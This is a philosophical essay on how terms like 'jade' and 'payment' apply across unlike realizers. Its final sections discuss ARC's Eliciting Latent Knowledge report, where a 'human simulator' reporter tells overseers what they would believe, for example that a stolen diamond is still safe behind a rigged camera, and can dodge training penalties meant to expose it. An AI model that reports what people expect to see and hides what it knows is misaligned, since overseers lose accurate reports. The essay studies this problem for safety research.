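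The French chemist Alexis Damour analysed nephrite in 1846. British and French soldiers looted the Summer Palace in Beijing in 1860, and many of its jade objects ended up in Europe. When Damour analysed some intensely green pieces, he found they differed chemically from nephrite, and in 1863 he named their mineral jadeite. Europeans had therefore moved the word from one mineral to another and later applied it to both. Nobody seems to have decided on the first change, or even to have noticed it. LaPorte's distinction between decision and discovery leaves out accidental changes like this one.

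Field's account fits this history fairly well, but it raises the problem of which candidates to include. In 1700 the European word had a historical link to jadeite, while most of the objects people called jade were nephrite. If jadeite alone counts as a candidate, then "this Chinese cup is jade" was neither true nor false of a nephrite cup, although any European dealer would have called it a clear case of jade. A supervaluationist can avoid this by ruling out the jadeite-only sharpening as inadmissible, which leaves nephrite alone and the two minerals together as candidates. On that view, it was unsettled in 1700 whether an Aztec jadeite amulet was jade, even though the Spaniards had coined the name for stones like it.

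These records don't refute Williamson. He could hold that the Chinese word already had a sharp boundary when the Burmese stone arrived, and that the carvers either happened to respect it or changed the word's meaning without knowing it. The records would look the same either way. Putnam has a reply as well. Hacking (2007), in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same*, calls LaPorte's criticisms interesting but stresses that Putnam made sameness of substance depend on our interests. For Putnam, two liquids are the same if they agree in their *important* physical properties, and importance varies with what we want to know, so the properties important to a carver may differ from those important to a chemist.

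The names of these stones are still changing. According to Lotus Gemology's *From Fei Cui to Jadeite and Back*, the gem that most of the world calls jadeite is a rock of three minerals, jadeite, omphacite and kosmochlor. The grains are too small for ordinary laboratory instruments to determine the mixture reliably. On 1 July 2023 Lotus Gemology, a gem-testing laboratory, replaced all three mineral names with "fei cui" in its reports on such stones.

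Analysis showed that the gem is a mixture, but the laboratory decided what to call it. If someone asks the machine whether the stone in a ring is jadeite, a good answer may depend on whether they mean the mineral or the gem that dealers have long sold under that name. Further analysis could show how much of the mineral the stone contains, but not which of the two they meant.

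## Which kinds of question can be answered truly

Even if payment is not a kind, the machine may be able to tell Ann truthfully that she has paid Bo. The argument for this has three premises:

1. "Ann has paid Bo" is true if and only if something that happened between them falls in the extension of "payment".
2. The functional condition in the concept fixes that extension: an event belongs to it if and only if it discharges a debt by a transfer that the creditor accepts.
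3. Each payment is some event that the machine can describe.

On Friday Ann hands Bo two ten-dollar notes. The machine has a description of this event, and the event pays off her debt, so "yes" is a true answer to whether she has repaid him. None of these premises mentions a law or a kind. Similarly, a Paris baker can truly say that his flour was transported to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, even though Fodor was surely right that no science has laws about the things that fit that description.

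The first two premises are enough to make "yes" the true answer on Friday, but a machine that answered "yes" to every question would also be right about Ann. The third premise, which relies on token identity, lets the answer depend on what happened. This requires the machine's description to differ between cases where Ann has paid and cases where she has not. If the machine could not distinguish real notes from good forgeries, it would give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one.

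### Does a true sentence need a matching property?

One objection to the first premise is that describing a thing truly means attributing a property to it. If there is no property of being a payment, nothing has it, so "Ann has paid Bo" is never true.

The philosopher David Armstrong's theory of properties seems to support this objection. *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis 1983) explains that Armstrong believed in universals, which are wholly present in every thing that has them. He thought universals are sparse, and that the only ones are those that account for how things resemble each other and what they can cause. He would therefore reject "golden or wooden" as a universal, along with "not golden" and "owned by Fred". A gold ring and a wooden spoon are both golden or wooden, but this does not make them alike. Payment would presumably not be a universal either, for the same reason.

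But the spoon is still golden or wooden, because it is wooden, whether or not a universal corresponds to that description. Armstrong's theory would threaten the first premise only if he had also held that every true description names a universal, and he did not. Lewis remarks that nobody was readier than Armstrong to insist that things can share a description without sharing a nature.

Lewis thought that a theory of meaning needs more properties than Armstrong allowed. In "Red is a colour" and "Humility is a virtue", the first word seems to stand for something, but there is probably no universal of redness or humility. Armstrong had to paraphrase such sentences before he could interpret them, and Lewis worried that paraphrasing them one at a time would leave no systematic account of meaning. He proposed that any class of possible things, actual or not, is a property, however varied its members,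 and that to have the property is to belong to the class. Every description, even an infinitely long one, then expresses a property.

These properties are so abundant that we can't use them to tell which things resemble each other. Ten objects on a table form 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, classes. Any two of the objects share 256 of these classes, since each of the other eight can be in or out, and 512 classes contain just one of the two. These numbers are the same for two new pennies as for a penny and a cabbage. Lewis therefore picked out a small minority of *natural* properties, which account for resemblance and causal powers. He allowed naturalness to come in degrees. Being metallic, for example, might be fairly natural because it corresponds to a family of closely related universals.

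So a word can express a property that is not at all natural. Lewis gave an example close to the case of payment. He accepted that everyone in pain has something in common, which is being in some state that plays the role of pain, though presumably not the same state in each case. Armstrong's theory doesn't allow a universal of this sort, but there is a class of those who are in such a state. Similarly, Ann's handover belongs to the class of events that discharge a debt by an accepted transfer.

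In *Universals*, Armstrong called philosophers who unreflectively replace properties with classes "immoderate Nominalists". He may have been right that a class does not explain what its members share, but the first premise requires only that the word applies to what Ann did, not such an explanation. It also does not require Lewis's merely possible things, because the question is about an actual Friday.

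Kim's more radical option, on which the concept of pain matches no property in the world, is also consistent with the premise. Derk Pereboom and Hilary Kornblith had objected that if pain reduces separately in each species, the pains of different species have nothing in common, which amounts to eliminating pain. Kim replied that particular pains would remain, and that shared criteria, such as hardness and colour in the case of jade, are enough to determine whether a word applies correctly. The criteria for "payment" would likewise determine whether the word applies to Ann's two notes, even if payment were not a property.

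### Could "payment" refer to something more uniform?

According to the second premise, the functional condition fixes which events are payments. But Lewis also thought that words tend to refer to the more natural of the available candidates, which could be a problem for this premise.

Lewis was responding to an argument of Putnam's. If the only constraint on interpreting our words is that our theories should come out true, then we can reinterpret "Ann" as a name for the Moon, as long as we adjust every other word to match. "Has paid Bo" would then apply to the Moon if and only if Ann has paid Bo, and every sentence would keep its truth value. Countless other reinterpretations would work too, so nothing would make "Ann" refer to Ann. Lewis thought that words plainly do have fairly definite meanings, so there must be another constraint. He proposed that the more natural something is, the more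 eligible it is to be what a word refers to.

Jadeite is a more natural candidate for what "jade" refers to than "jadeite or nephrite". If naturalness were all that mattered, "jade" would refer to jadeite alone, and everyone who called a nephrite cup jade would have been wrong. "Payment" might likewise refer only to the most uniform group of payments, perhaps transfers between bank accounts, and the machine's "yes" about the two notes would then be false.

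But Lewis made naturalness only one factor, to be weighed against others such as whether an interpretation makes people's beliefs true. Suppose people have called 1,000 stones jade, of which 600 are jadeite and 400 nephrite. If "jade" means jadeite, 400 of those statements are false, which counts heavily against this interpretation even though it gives the word a more natural meaning. If only three of the stones were nephrite, it would be more plausible that "jade" meant jadeite and people had made three mistakes. We treat "gold" this way, since someone who learns that a nugget is pyrite stops calling it gold. Lewis gave no formula for weighing the factors, so his theory does not settle the cases in between.

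The case of payment is easier. If "payment" referred only to bank transfers, almost everything people said about payment before there were banks would be false. It would also be false that Ann can pay with notes, which is about as certain as anything people believe about money. The gain in naturalness would be slight, because bank transfers are themselves very mixed and include some that clerks made with pen and ink.

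Naturalness can even support the second premise. Lewis discussed a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Quaddition is an operation that matches addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever one of the numbers exceeds a certain limit. A pupil who has only worked with small numbers has done nothing to show that she means addition rather than quaddition by "+". Lewis answered that she does mean addition, because instances of adding are alike in a way that instances of quadding are not. He thought someone could mean quaddition, but would have to go out of her way to do it.

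We can invent a similar rival to payment. Let a *snayment* be a discharge of a debt before the year 2100 or a sneeze from then on. Everything that people have so far called a payment is also a snayment, so past use of the word cannot show which they meant. We can say they meant payment partly because snayment is a much less natural candidate. Naturalness does not help with the unsettled cases, such as the electricity credit that one program accepts from another, where the candidates may be about equally natural.

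### Yes and no

The true answer to "Has Ann paid Bo?" on Friday is therefore "yes". One payment is enough to make it true. The answer implies nothing about how other payments work, so the machine does not need to know whether shells or cheques would have had the same effects.

"No" can be true in the same way, although the events that are not payments are even more varied than payments and include sneezes, gifts and handovers of forged notes. The answer does not require these events to have anything in common, just as "this spoon is not golden" does not require a universal of being not golden.

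To know that Ann has not paid Bo, the machine has to rule out every form of payment, including any not on its list. Suppose that on Thursday it searches its record for notes, cheques and transfers, finds none, and answers "no". If Bo accepted a concert ticket from Ann on Wednesday in place of the money, this answer is false. If there was no ticket, the answer is true only by luck, because the machine would have said the same either way. Unless it has a test for what counts as payment as well as a list, it should say only "I have found no payment by note, cheque or transfer", which is true in both cases.

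### How many payments?

Suppose Ann settles the twenty dollars she owes Bo by handing him a ten-dollar note and sending him ten dollars from her phone. The machine's list has one entry for handovers of notes and another for transfers, so it finds two matches, though Ann has settled only one debt. Bo might call this one payment in two parts, while his bookkeeper, who records notes and transfers separately, enters two payments.

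Both counts can be correct, because they count different things. If the question is how many debts people have settled with Bo, the machine must count each mixed case only once. Suppose that in one month twelve settlements involved notes and nine involved transfers, including three that involved both. Then there were 12 + 9 − 3 = 18 settlements, whereas adding up the matches would give 21.

The machine can also undercount. Suppose Cy owes Bo twenty dollars for a lamp and thirty for a chair, and pays both debts with one fifty-dollar transfer. The list then has only one match for two settled debts.

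"How many?" therefore has a true answer once the asker has made clear what to count. To find it, the machine must recognise the realizers and use the debts to work out which of them belong to the same settlement. If it is not settled whether one case counts, the true answer may have to be something like "eighteen, or nineteen if the electricity credit counts".

### General claims

Some general questions are no harder than particular ones. "Did every payment to Bo last year come from Ann?" concerns a finite number of past events, and a machine with a complete record can check them one by one. Others can be answered from the concept itself. The answer to "Does every payment reduce what somebody owes?" is yes for any means of payment that people ever invent, because an event that discharged no debt would not be a payment in the sense used here.

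"Do payments to Bo arrive within a minute?" belongs to neither group if Ann means it to cover next week as well as last year. The answer "yes" is true if every payment to Bo, by whatever means, arrives within a minute, whether or not payment is a kind. Kim likewise doubted how far the evidence supports "jade is green", not whether it is true.

A general answer can be true, but giving it is justified only if the machine's evidence covers each relevant realizer or there is some reason to expect the others to behave the same way. Statements about the past are safer than predictions, though people often hear them as predictions.

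### Why did Bo stop asking for the money?

The machine could answer "because Ann paid him" or "because Ann handed him two ten-dollar notes". Stephen Yablo's *Mental Causation* (1992) gives a reason to prefer the first answer, which is more general. In his example, trainers have taught a pigeon called Sophie to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Woodward's *Proportionality* (2021) uses this example to compare the explanation that she pecked because the target was red with the explanation that she pecked because it was scarlet. The second leaves out that she would also have pecked at a crimson target.

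Yablo called a cause *proportional* to its effect when it is neither too specific nor too general. In a passage that Harbecke quotes, he wrote that proportional causes contain much that is causally important "but not too much that is causally unimportant". "Because the target was coloured" would be too general, since Sophie ignores blue targets.

"Because Ann paid him" seems proportional in this sense. Bo would also have stopped asking if she had sent a transfer, so the answer doesn't need to mention the notes. "Because Ann gave him something" is too general, because he would have gone on asking if she had given him a book. But the right level of detail depends on the effect being explained. If someone asks why Bo's wallet is thicker, the machine should mention the notes. "Because Ann paid him" would be too general, since a transfer would not have made the wallet thicker.

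Under Kim's principle of causal inheritance, however, this payment has only the causal powers of the handover that realized it, so its being a payment adds none. Lewis took a similar view of fragility. He thought that when a glass breaks, the cause is the stress frozen into it, not its fragility, which is too disjunctive and depends too much on things outside the glass. The same is true of being a payment, so Lewis might have denied that this property causes anything, even though his abundant properties allow "Ann has paid Bo" to be true.

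Yablo answered that the two causes do not compete. He compared a mental state and its physical realizer to red and scarlet. Being scarlet is a specific way of being red, and nobody thinks that a target's redness and its scarlet shade compete as causes of Sophie's pecking. *Determining the Mental-to-Physical Relationship* (2025) explains that on this model, being in a certain neural state is a specific way of being in pain. One objection is that a pain already feels completely specific, so no physical detail could make it more so. Jessica Wilson replied that two pains might feel exactly alike and still differ neurally.

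That objection has little force for payments, since nobody would think "Ann paid" is completely specific. A more relevant objection comes from *Crimson brain, red mind*, which argues that specific versions of one general property have to exclude each other, as scarlet and crimson do, and that physical realizers do not meet this requirement. Ann can settle a single debt partly with notes and partly by phone transfer, so means of payment do not exclude each other as shades do. The comparison with colours is therefore imperfect, but handing over the notes may still have been, in those surroundings, Ann's specific way of paying.

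Philosophers disagree about whether proportionality can answer Kim. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* argues that it cannot protect mental or special-science causes from exclusion by physical ones. *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (2021) offers a new version of the idea, on which special-science properties can be proportional causes. In *Disproportional mental causation*, Tiehen (2011) describes counterexamples to Yablo's account and to any other on which a mental state and its realizer compete to be the cause. He prefers accounts without such competition.

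Thomasson, in *A Nonreductivist Solution to Mental Causation*, separates explanations in terms of causes from explanations in terms of what determines what, and argues that they do not compete either. In Ann's case, a cause would answer "Why did Bo stop asking?" To answer "Why did handing over the notes count as paying?", the machine would have to give the facts that made it a payment, such as the debt, the law and Bo's acceptance. If it confused the two types of explanation, it could say something true that didn't answer the question it was asked.

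The AI can answer truly without settling this dispute. By token identity, Ann's payment is the same event as her handover of the notes, taken together with its surroundings. If the handover led Bo to stop asking, then so did the payment. Kim's argument casts doubt on whether the event had this effect *because* it was a payment.

Yablo made the stronger claim that in Sophie's case the explanation in terms of scarlet is false. If so, the machine's "because she handed him two notes" would also be false. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober attacked this type of claim in 2012 with a mathematical example. Suppose that Y depends on X, and that Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X is 3 on some occasion, it seems wrong to deny that this caused Y to be 6 just because an X of 22 would have had the same effect.

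Woodward agrees with them and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. A causal claim is false if it states a dependence that does not exist, and less informative if it omits one that does. "Because the target was scarlet" has only the second fault. On this view both of the machine's answers are true, but "because Ann paid him" is better. Thomas Bontly suggested in 2005 that such preferences come from the way people use language and not from causation itself. That would still give a machine that answers people's questions a reason to respect them. In experiments published in 2000, Lien and Cheng found that considerations of this sort strongly influence people's causal judgments, though Woodward knew of no other such experiments.

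The better answer also takes more knowledge to justify. "Because Ann paid him" suggests that a transfer, a realizer that did not occur, would have worked too. A machine that had only observed creditors receiving notes could use the notes to explain what happened on Friday, but it would have less reason to say that a transfer would have had the same effect.

Loewer discusses an extreme version of this difficulty. In the 1920s, large amounts of paper money entered the German economy and people hoarded gold coins. A demon that knew the earlier physical state of the world, all the laws of physics, and which physical states realize which economic ones could derive the hoarding. Loewer says that Fodor and Philip Kitcher think the demon would still lack the explanation, because it would not see that bad money also drives out good in physically different cases.

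Kitcher's own example comes from John Arbuthnot, who found early in the eighteenth century that boys had outnumbered girls among London's births in each of the previous 82 years. Even if someone traced the physical history of every birth, the pattern would still look like an enormous coincidence. The biologist R. A. Fisher explained the pattern by the advantages natural selection gives to an unequal ratio in certain circumstances.

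Loewer thinks this underestimates the demon. If the economic law has no exceptions, the demon could go through every physical state that realizes the law's first half and check that each leads to a state that realizes the second. For a law with exceptions, the demon would also need to know which exceptions are compatible with the law. The machine in the example has only an unfinished list, so it cannot make this check. It can truthfully explain what happened on Friday. To explain why creditors in general stop asking, it needs something that also covers the cases missing from its list, such as the fact that the creditors have no debt left to collect.

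### What is payment?

A machine that relied on its own categories might answer this with its list of shells, printed paper and stored charges. Every entry could be correct, but the list wouldn't show why they belong together. Someone who memorised it wouldn't know whether a new phone app belonged on it.

Ned Block raised a similar problem when he asked what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them pains. One of Kim's answers was that they all fall under the disjunction of their realizers, which has the same fault as the machine's list. His other answer was that pains share a pattern of causes and effects. He admitted that they then have nothing *intrinsic* in common, nothing that belongs to them apart from their connections to other things, but pointed out that functionalists have to accept this too.

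The good answer for payment is also the functional condition that a debtor discharges a debt by a transfer the creditor accepts. The machine can give this answer truly by repeating a definition it learned from people. But it may have no single category for debt either, so a correct definition is poor evidence that it can recognise a payment. Asking it about the phone app would be a better test.

A list is the right answer to some questions that sound similar. If Ann asks a shopkeeper what counts as payment in the shop, "cash or cards" is a true and complete answer, because the shopkeeper has decided to take nothing else.

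### When a true answer misleads

Suppose the machine has a record of all 200 payments that Bo has ever received. All were transfers between accounts at the same bank, and each arrived within a minute. Ann asks how quickly payments reach Bo, and the machine answers, "Every payment to Bo so far has arrived within a minute." This is true. Ann then posts a cheque on the morning her debt to Bo is due, and Bo receives it three days late. She has applied the answer to a means of payment that the evidence didn't cover, and she couldn't tell that from the word "payment".

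Percentages can mislead in the same way. Suppose 990 of 1,000 payments in Ann's town were transfers, which all left a record, and ten were in cash, which left none. It is true that 99 per cent of these payments left a record, but if Ann is about to pay in cash and wants to be able to prove it later, the useful figure is zero. The percentage also depends on how people pay. If half the transfers were made in cash instead, it would fall to about 50, even though neither method had changed.

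Even a claim that is true of every realizer can give a false impression of the evidence for it. If the machine has examined only jadeite and answers that jade is green, its answer is true as long as nephrite is green too. But a buyer of nephrite who relies on that answer has no better reason to believe it than if the machine had guessed. If the machine answers the same way about a property that the two minerals don't share, it will tell her something false about nephrite.

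A careful answer would therefore say which realizers the evidence covers. The machine could have said, "All 200 payments to Bo arrived within a minute, and all 200 were transfers within one bank." This is only slightly longer, and it would have made Ann think about the cheque. The machine cannot list every means of payment it has not observed, because that list is open-ended, but it can mention the ones Ann is likely to use. "I have no evidence about cheques" may be the most useful thing it can tell her.

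The machine can also explain the regularity, if it has an explanation. Transfers to Bo are quick because one bank holds both accounts and only has to change its own records. Once Ann knows this, she can work out that a cheque drawn on another bank may take longer. She can also work out whether to expect a delay with a payment method that neither she nor the machine has come across, if she can find out whether it has to go through a second bank.

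## How a machine could learn which of its states count

When Ann asks how long a new means of payment will take to reach Bo, she already knows that it is a means of payment. The machine has to learn this from people, who describe events in human terms and observe much less of them than the machine does.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) took up a wider version of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety. They asked how to train an accurate predictive model to report facts that it relies on but its users cannot see. Part of the problem, which they called ontology identification, is finding out how the model's categories correspond to human ones.

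### A map from the machine's states to ours

Christiano has expressed the correspondence as a function between two sets. Let S be the set of states of the world as people describe them, and S′ the set of states as the machine describes them. A state here is a whole course of events, such as "Ann borrows twenty dollars on Monday and repays it on Friday". The matching states in S′ follow paper, ink and electric charges through the same week. A translation map c takes each machine state to a human one:

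- c: S′ → S

Many machine states can map to the same human state. If one fibre in a banknote had lain differently, the machine would be in a different state, but c would still map that state to "Ann repays it on Friday".

Let H be the set of human states in which Ann has paid Bo. The machine's open-ended disjunction for "Ann has paid Bo" is then the set of all machine states that c sends into H:

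- {s′ in S′ : c(s′) is in H}

So a machine that can compute c doesn't need to store the list. It can apply c to any state and check whether the result is in H.

In practice neither people nor machines know exactly which state the world is in. They have observations, such as a video, which Christiano writes as ω. The machine has a probability distribution P′ over its own states, and O′(s′) is what the sensors would record if s′ were the true state. People have a distribution P over human states and a matching function O. Finally, a function called Answer takes a question q and a distribution over human states and produces a reply in ordinary language. The intended answer is:

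- Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

From the inside outwards, the machine works out how likely each of its states is given the observations, translates the result with c, and replies. The human answer leaves out the machine's model altogether:

- Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

This is what a person would reply after seeing the same observations and reasoning perfectly from human beliefs.

Suppose a video shows Ann handing Bo two banknotes. The machine detects slight irregularities in how the paper bends and assigns a probability of 0.9 to the notes being forged. The map c sends the states with forged notes to "Ann has not paid", so the intended answer is that she has probably not paid. A person sees nothing odd in the video. If one such handover in a thousand involves forged notes, the human answer is that Ann has paid, with a probability of 0.999.

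Christiano and his co-authors don't expect real systems to reason this tidily. They use simple models as tests because they want a training method that works however the machine thinks, and a method that fails in a simple case doesn't meet that standard.

### What six labels leave open

The machine has to learn c from examples. Suppose it sorts the events that might bear on Ann's debt into ten types, and a person has labelled six of them.

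| Type of event | Label | Does it discharge the debt? | Would an onlooker call it payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover of genuine notes | Payment | Yes | Yes |
| Bank transfer | Payment | Yes | Yes |
| Cashier's cheque taken for the debt | Payment | Yes | Yes |
| Handover of play money | Not payment | No | No |
| Birthday gift of money | Not payment | No | No |
| Sneeze | Not payment | No | No |
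| Concert ticket accepted instead of money | None | Yes | Yes |
| Credit in a new phone app, accepted by Bo | None | Yes | Yes |
| Change in a test copy of the bank's database | None | No | No |
| Handover of perfect forgeries | None | No | Yes |

If the machine has only the labels, each of the other four types may or may not be payment, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways of completing the list. The concert ticket counts as payment in eight of them. If all sixteen are equally likely, the probability that the ticket counts is one half, the same as without any labels. This is also true of the other three types. The machine learns nothing about these four types from the six labels, just as Kim thought that we learn nothing about nephrite from samples of jadeite.

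Each further label halves the number of completions, so four more would leave only one. But a thousand unlabelled types would require a thousand labels, and no finite number would be enough for an open-ended list. The machine also cannot make progress by guessing that the ticket counts and then training on its guess, because that adds no information about tickets.

Knowing a functional test helps much more. If the machine can work out whether an event discharges the debt by a transfer that Bo accepts, it can fill in all four gaps at once, leaving only one of the sixteen completions.

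Unfortunately, the last column of the table also fits all six labels and leaves a single completion. A machine that learned to predict what an onlooker would say would make no mistakes in training. It would differ from the functional test only on the perfect forgeries, where it would tell Bo that he had been paid.

### Does a concept that people can learn need a pattern?

People learn the word "payment" from a limited number of cases and then mostly agree about new ones. If they were only guessing, two people would agree about all four unlabelled types one time in sixteen. Something must therefore rule out most of the completions for them, and if the machine could use the same thing, it might learn the concept as people do.

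Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), writing about moral words in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, thought that this must be a pattern in the cases themselves. In their example, we learn that someone broke a promise and judge the action wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and we judge it right. When we learn that many more lives were lost as a result, we judge it wrong again. Each change in judgement follows from new descriptive information.

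Tsu (2012) explains the general argument in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* before criticising it. People are finite, so they can't learn a concept by meeting every case it applies to, yet they can apply it correctly to new cases. According to Jackson, Pettit and Smith, the best explanation is that the cases have something in common at the lower level and that learners have learned to recognise it, even if it is enormously complex and nobody can put it into words.

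What games have in common may itself be a disjunction. Suppose tennis and chess share feature F1, chess and patience share F2, and patience and juggling share F3. No feature belongs to all four games, but each game has F1, F2 or F3. Tsu contrasts this with the trivial property of being tennis, chess, patience or juggling. The contrast matters to a learner because a list of the games it has already met won't help it classify skipping, but the features might, since skipping could have F2.

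On the opposing view, evaluative concepts are *shapeless*. Wrong actions, for instance, may have nothing in common that we could state without evaluative words. Tsu quotes John McDowell, who argued that however many things we list that an evaluative term covers, there may be no descriptive way to group just those things together. Debbie Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who believes in irreducibly "thick" concepts, such as "cruel", which both describe and evaluate, has to accept that they are shapeless too. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, agrees that descriptive classifications appear unable to capture evaluative ones, but explains this by general factors that are not specific to evaluation. If he is right, the same could be true of "payment".

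Defenders of shapelessness still have to explain how anyone learns a shapeless concept, and Tsu collects several suggestions. One, which he takes from Jonathan Dancy, is that we may learn what is typical of birds, for example, and not what is common to all of them. This relies on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's finding that people recognise robins as birds faster than they recognise penguins. John Horty suggests that we learn rules with exceptions, such as that birds fly unless they are penguins.

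Either suggestion may be true of people, but neither helps the machine much with the hard cases. A perfect forgery looks far more like a typical payment than a concert ticket does. A rule that handing over notes settles the debt unless the notes are forged is correct, but it only moves the problem to the exceptions, which are also open-ended.

McDowell himself attributes the unity to competent speakers, who share interests, feelings and a sense of what resembles what. Wittgenstein called this a form of life. In Tsu's example, an elderly Chinese man puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A foreigner could watch several such dances and notice everything they had in common without seeing why they count as acts of filial piety.

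This would let the machine learn in a different way, by building a good model of the people who use the word and predicting how they would respond to a new case. Their responses would depend on what they know. Someone who knew all the facts about the forged notes would say that Ann had not paid, but someone who had only seen the video would say that she had. A machine that learns from onlookers' responses therefore learns the last column of the table.

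Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that something has to narrow down the possibilities, but it doesn't follow that this must be a pattern in the events themselves. Tsu points out that we apply "jade" consistently to two unlike minerals, but this shows little about open-ended concepts, since anyone can memorise a list of two. Tin openers are a better case. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, remark that tin openers are physical objects although physics doesn't capture how we group them. A child can still learn the concept, because the pattern is in what tin openers do, which is open tins.

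Such a pattern is enough if the machine can predict an event's effects and recognise the relevant one. An open tin is easy to recognise physically, but the end of a debt is another disjunction in the machine's terms. The machine may therefore have to start from a few effects it can identify, such as what a court would order if it knew everything that had happened, and use those to test new events. It must still pick out courts and their orders in its own model, but there are far fewer kinds of court order than kinds of payment.

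Moral concepts may be harder to learn, because people don't agree on any test for wrongness that could take the place of the court's order. So the debate about shapelessness doesn't settle whether a machine could learn "payment". McNaughton and Rawling also separate the question of whether there is a pattern from their own claim that some facts are irreducibly normative, which they would hold even if there were one.

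### A component that translates and one that imitates

The ARC report centres on the risk that a machine will learn the onlooker's answer. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One component, the predictor, uses the video so far and a plan of action to predict what the camera will show next. Another, the reporter, has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The trainers teach the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will keep answering truthfully in harder ones.

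Now suppose that a plan would let a thief take the diamond and rig the camera to keep showing it. The predictor's calculations must reflect the tampering somewhere, because the tampering is why it predicts that the diamond will appear on the video. A *direct translator* reads off what happens to the diamond according to those calculations and answers "no". A *human simulator* uses only the plan and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and answers "yes". In Christiano's notation, the translator computes the intended answer and the simulator computes the human answer.

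Both give the same answers wherever people can tell what happened, so no amount of training on such cases will separate them. If the trainers sometimes make mistakes, the simulator matches the training answers better because it copies those mistakes.

Translation might be fairly simple for the diamond. If the predictor records what is at each position in space, the translator can search the positions inside the vault for a diamond. Payment is harder to translate because it has no fixed location or form.

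### What a longer list costs

Training methods often favour the simpler of two solutions that fit the data equally well, and trainers can strengthen this preference by penalising complexity. At first this seems to help the translator, because it only has to locate each human concept in the predictor, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world and draw conclusions.

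Christiano and colleagues found that the advantage can reverse. The simulator's complexity depends on the human model, which stays the same size as the predictor grows, while the translator's complexity also depends on the predictor. If the machine models the world in terms of molecules instead of solid objects, or atoms or fields instead of molecules, the translator needs more and more steps to work out how many people are in a room. They admitted that this example isn't very realistic and that the physical world is only finitely complex, but they thought translation might already be complicated for existing neural networks.

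They wrote about larger predictors, not longer disjunctions, but a longer disjunction is one way the translator can grow. Suppose, with invented figures, that the human simulator takes 5,000 units of description, while a translator that works from a list takes 100 units plus 10 for each type of payment. With 50 types, the translator takes 600 units and is much simpler than the simulator. At 490 types, they are equal. With 1,000 types, the translator takes 10,100 units, and a training method that selects for simplicity will produce the simulator.

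A functional test could prevent this. If the test were 2,000 units long and covered every type of payment, new types would add nothing to its length, and the translator would stay simpler than the simulator. Other differences between the two ontologies might still make the translator longer. If the machine's model became finer, for example, the machine would have to find courts and creditors among smaller and smaller parts.

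Trainers could penalise computing time instead. The simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even a simple question, whereas the translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached. Christiano and colleagues thought this more promising. The penalty fails if the simulator can do the reasoning needed in training quickly, because translating from a large predictor could then still take longer. Very hard problems don't necessarily help either, since an encrypted message might be too hard for both reporters and so give the translator no advantage.

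They also considered penalising a reporter that answers only after the video has been predicted. A translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. A simulator also needs the prediction of what the camera will show afterwards, because a false screen might tear, for example, and reveal the theft. But a simulator can sometimes answer early too. Suppose the thief first rigs the camera so well that nobody could ever detect the tampering, and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though it may still be stolen. A reporter that answers as soon as the predictor has worked out *either* what is true *or* what people will believe would answer "yes" at that point.

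Another idea is to compare the reporter's answers across many cases. If Ann hands over forged notes in two almost identical videos, and people can see the forgery in only one of them, a simulator will report forgery in that one and payment in the other. The mismatch looks suspicious. A more sophisticated simulator might learn to keep its answers consistent in every way that people can check, though Christiano and colleagues thought their argument that it would was far from conclusive.

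### Teaching with cases that fool people

The perfect forgeries in the table have no labels. One correct label would rule out the onlooker's rule, but an onlooker would label the forgeries wrongly.

The ARC report suggests asking someone who knows more because they made the plan. In the vault example, one person operates the machinery and tries to fool another, then supplies the correct answers. In the payment example, Ann could forge some notes, hand them over on camera, and tell the trainers what she had done. A component that imitates an ordinary viewer of the video would then get some training cases wrong.

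A better imitator might get these cases right, because Ann's tricks draw on the same human knowledge that the viewer has. If there are a hundred known ways to forge a note and Ann uses one that an ordinary viewer might not think of, a component that imitates a viewer who checks for all hundred will catch it every time. Such a component would match all of Ann's labels but still miss a forgery that relied on a fact about paper or ink that no human knows.

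The trainers could then use AI assistants to teach people more of what the machine has learned. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this teaching could always keep up with the machine's learning. Ordinary machine learning may find an accurate model of the world with much less computation than finding the same facts in a form that people can follow. In their example, a system that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train than one that only predicts how proteins fold.

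People might not be able to label the cases by adopting the machine's model themselves, because the most accurate model may have no categories for diamonds or robbers, just as the machine in the example has none for payment. Someone who adopted such a model would have excellent predictions but couldn't tell which of them were about payments. They would need the translation map to produce the labels that were supposed to teach that map.

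Christiano and his co-authors did not think this made the problem hopeless. Someone who found the correct map might recognise it at once, because so many details would fit together. But they wanted a procedure that would show why a map was correct, and they didn't have one that worked in every case. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that the worst case of the general problem is solvable at perhaps 50 per cent.

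### A separate map for each machine

The map c starts from one machine's states, so a machine with different categories needs a different map. Kim's local reductions, one for each type of creature, are a useful model. One map might connect the states of a machine that tracks molecules to human concepts, and another might do the same for a machine that tracks electrical signals. If a machine's categories change during further training, its old map may stop working.

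The labelled examples can be reused with a new machine, because they pair a video or other record with a human answer, and neither depends on how a particular machine describes the world. A functional test stated in human terms can also be reused. But each new machine still has to learn where to find debts, courts and creditors in its own model.

This also suggests a way to tell the two reporters apart. A direct translator relies on the details of one predictor and would produce nonsense if attached to another, whereas a human simulator needs only the predicted video, so it should work with almost any predictor. The ARC report therefore considers penalising reporters that work with too many predictors. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking for the expected predictor and answering nonsensically when attached to any other. This check is easy if the predictor has a short description,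 as it might if it models a vast number of atoms that all obey a few simple laws.

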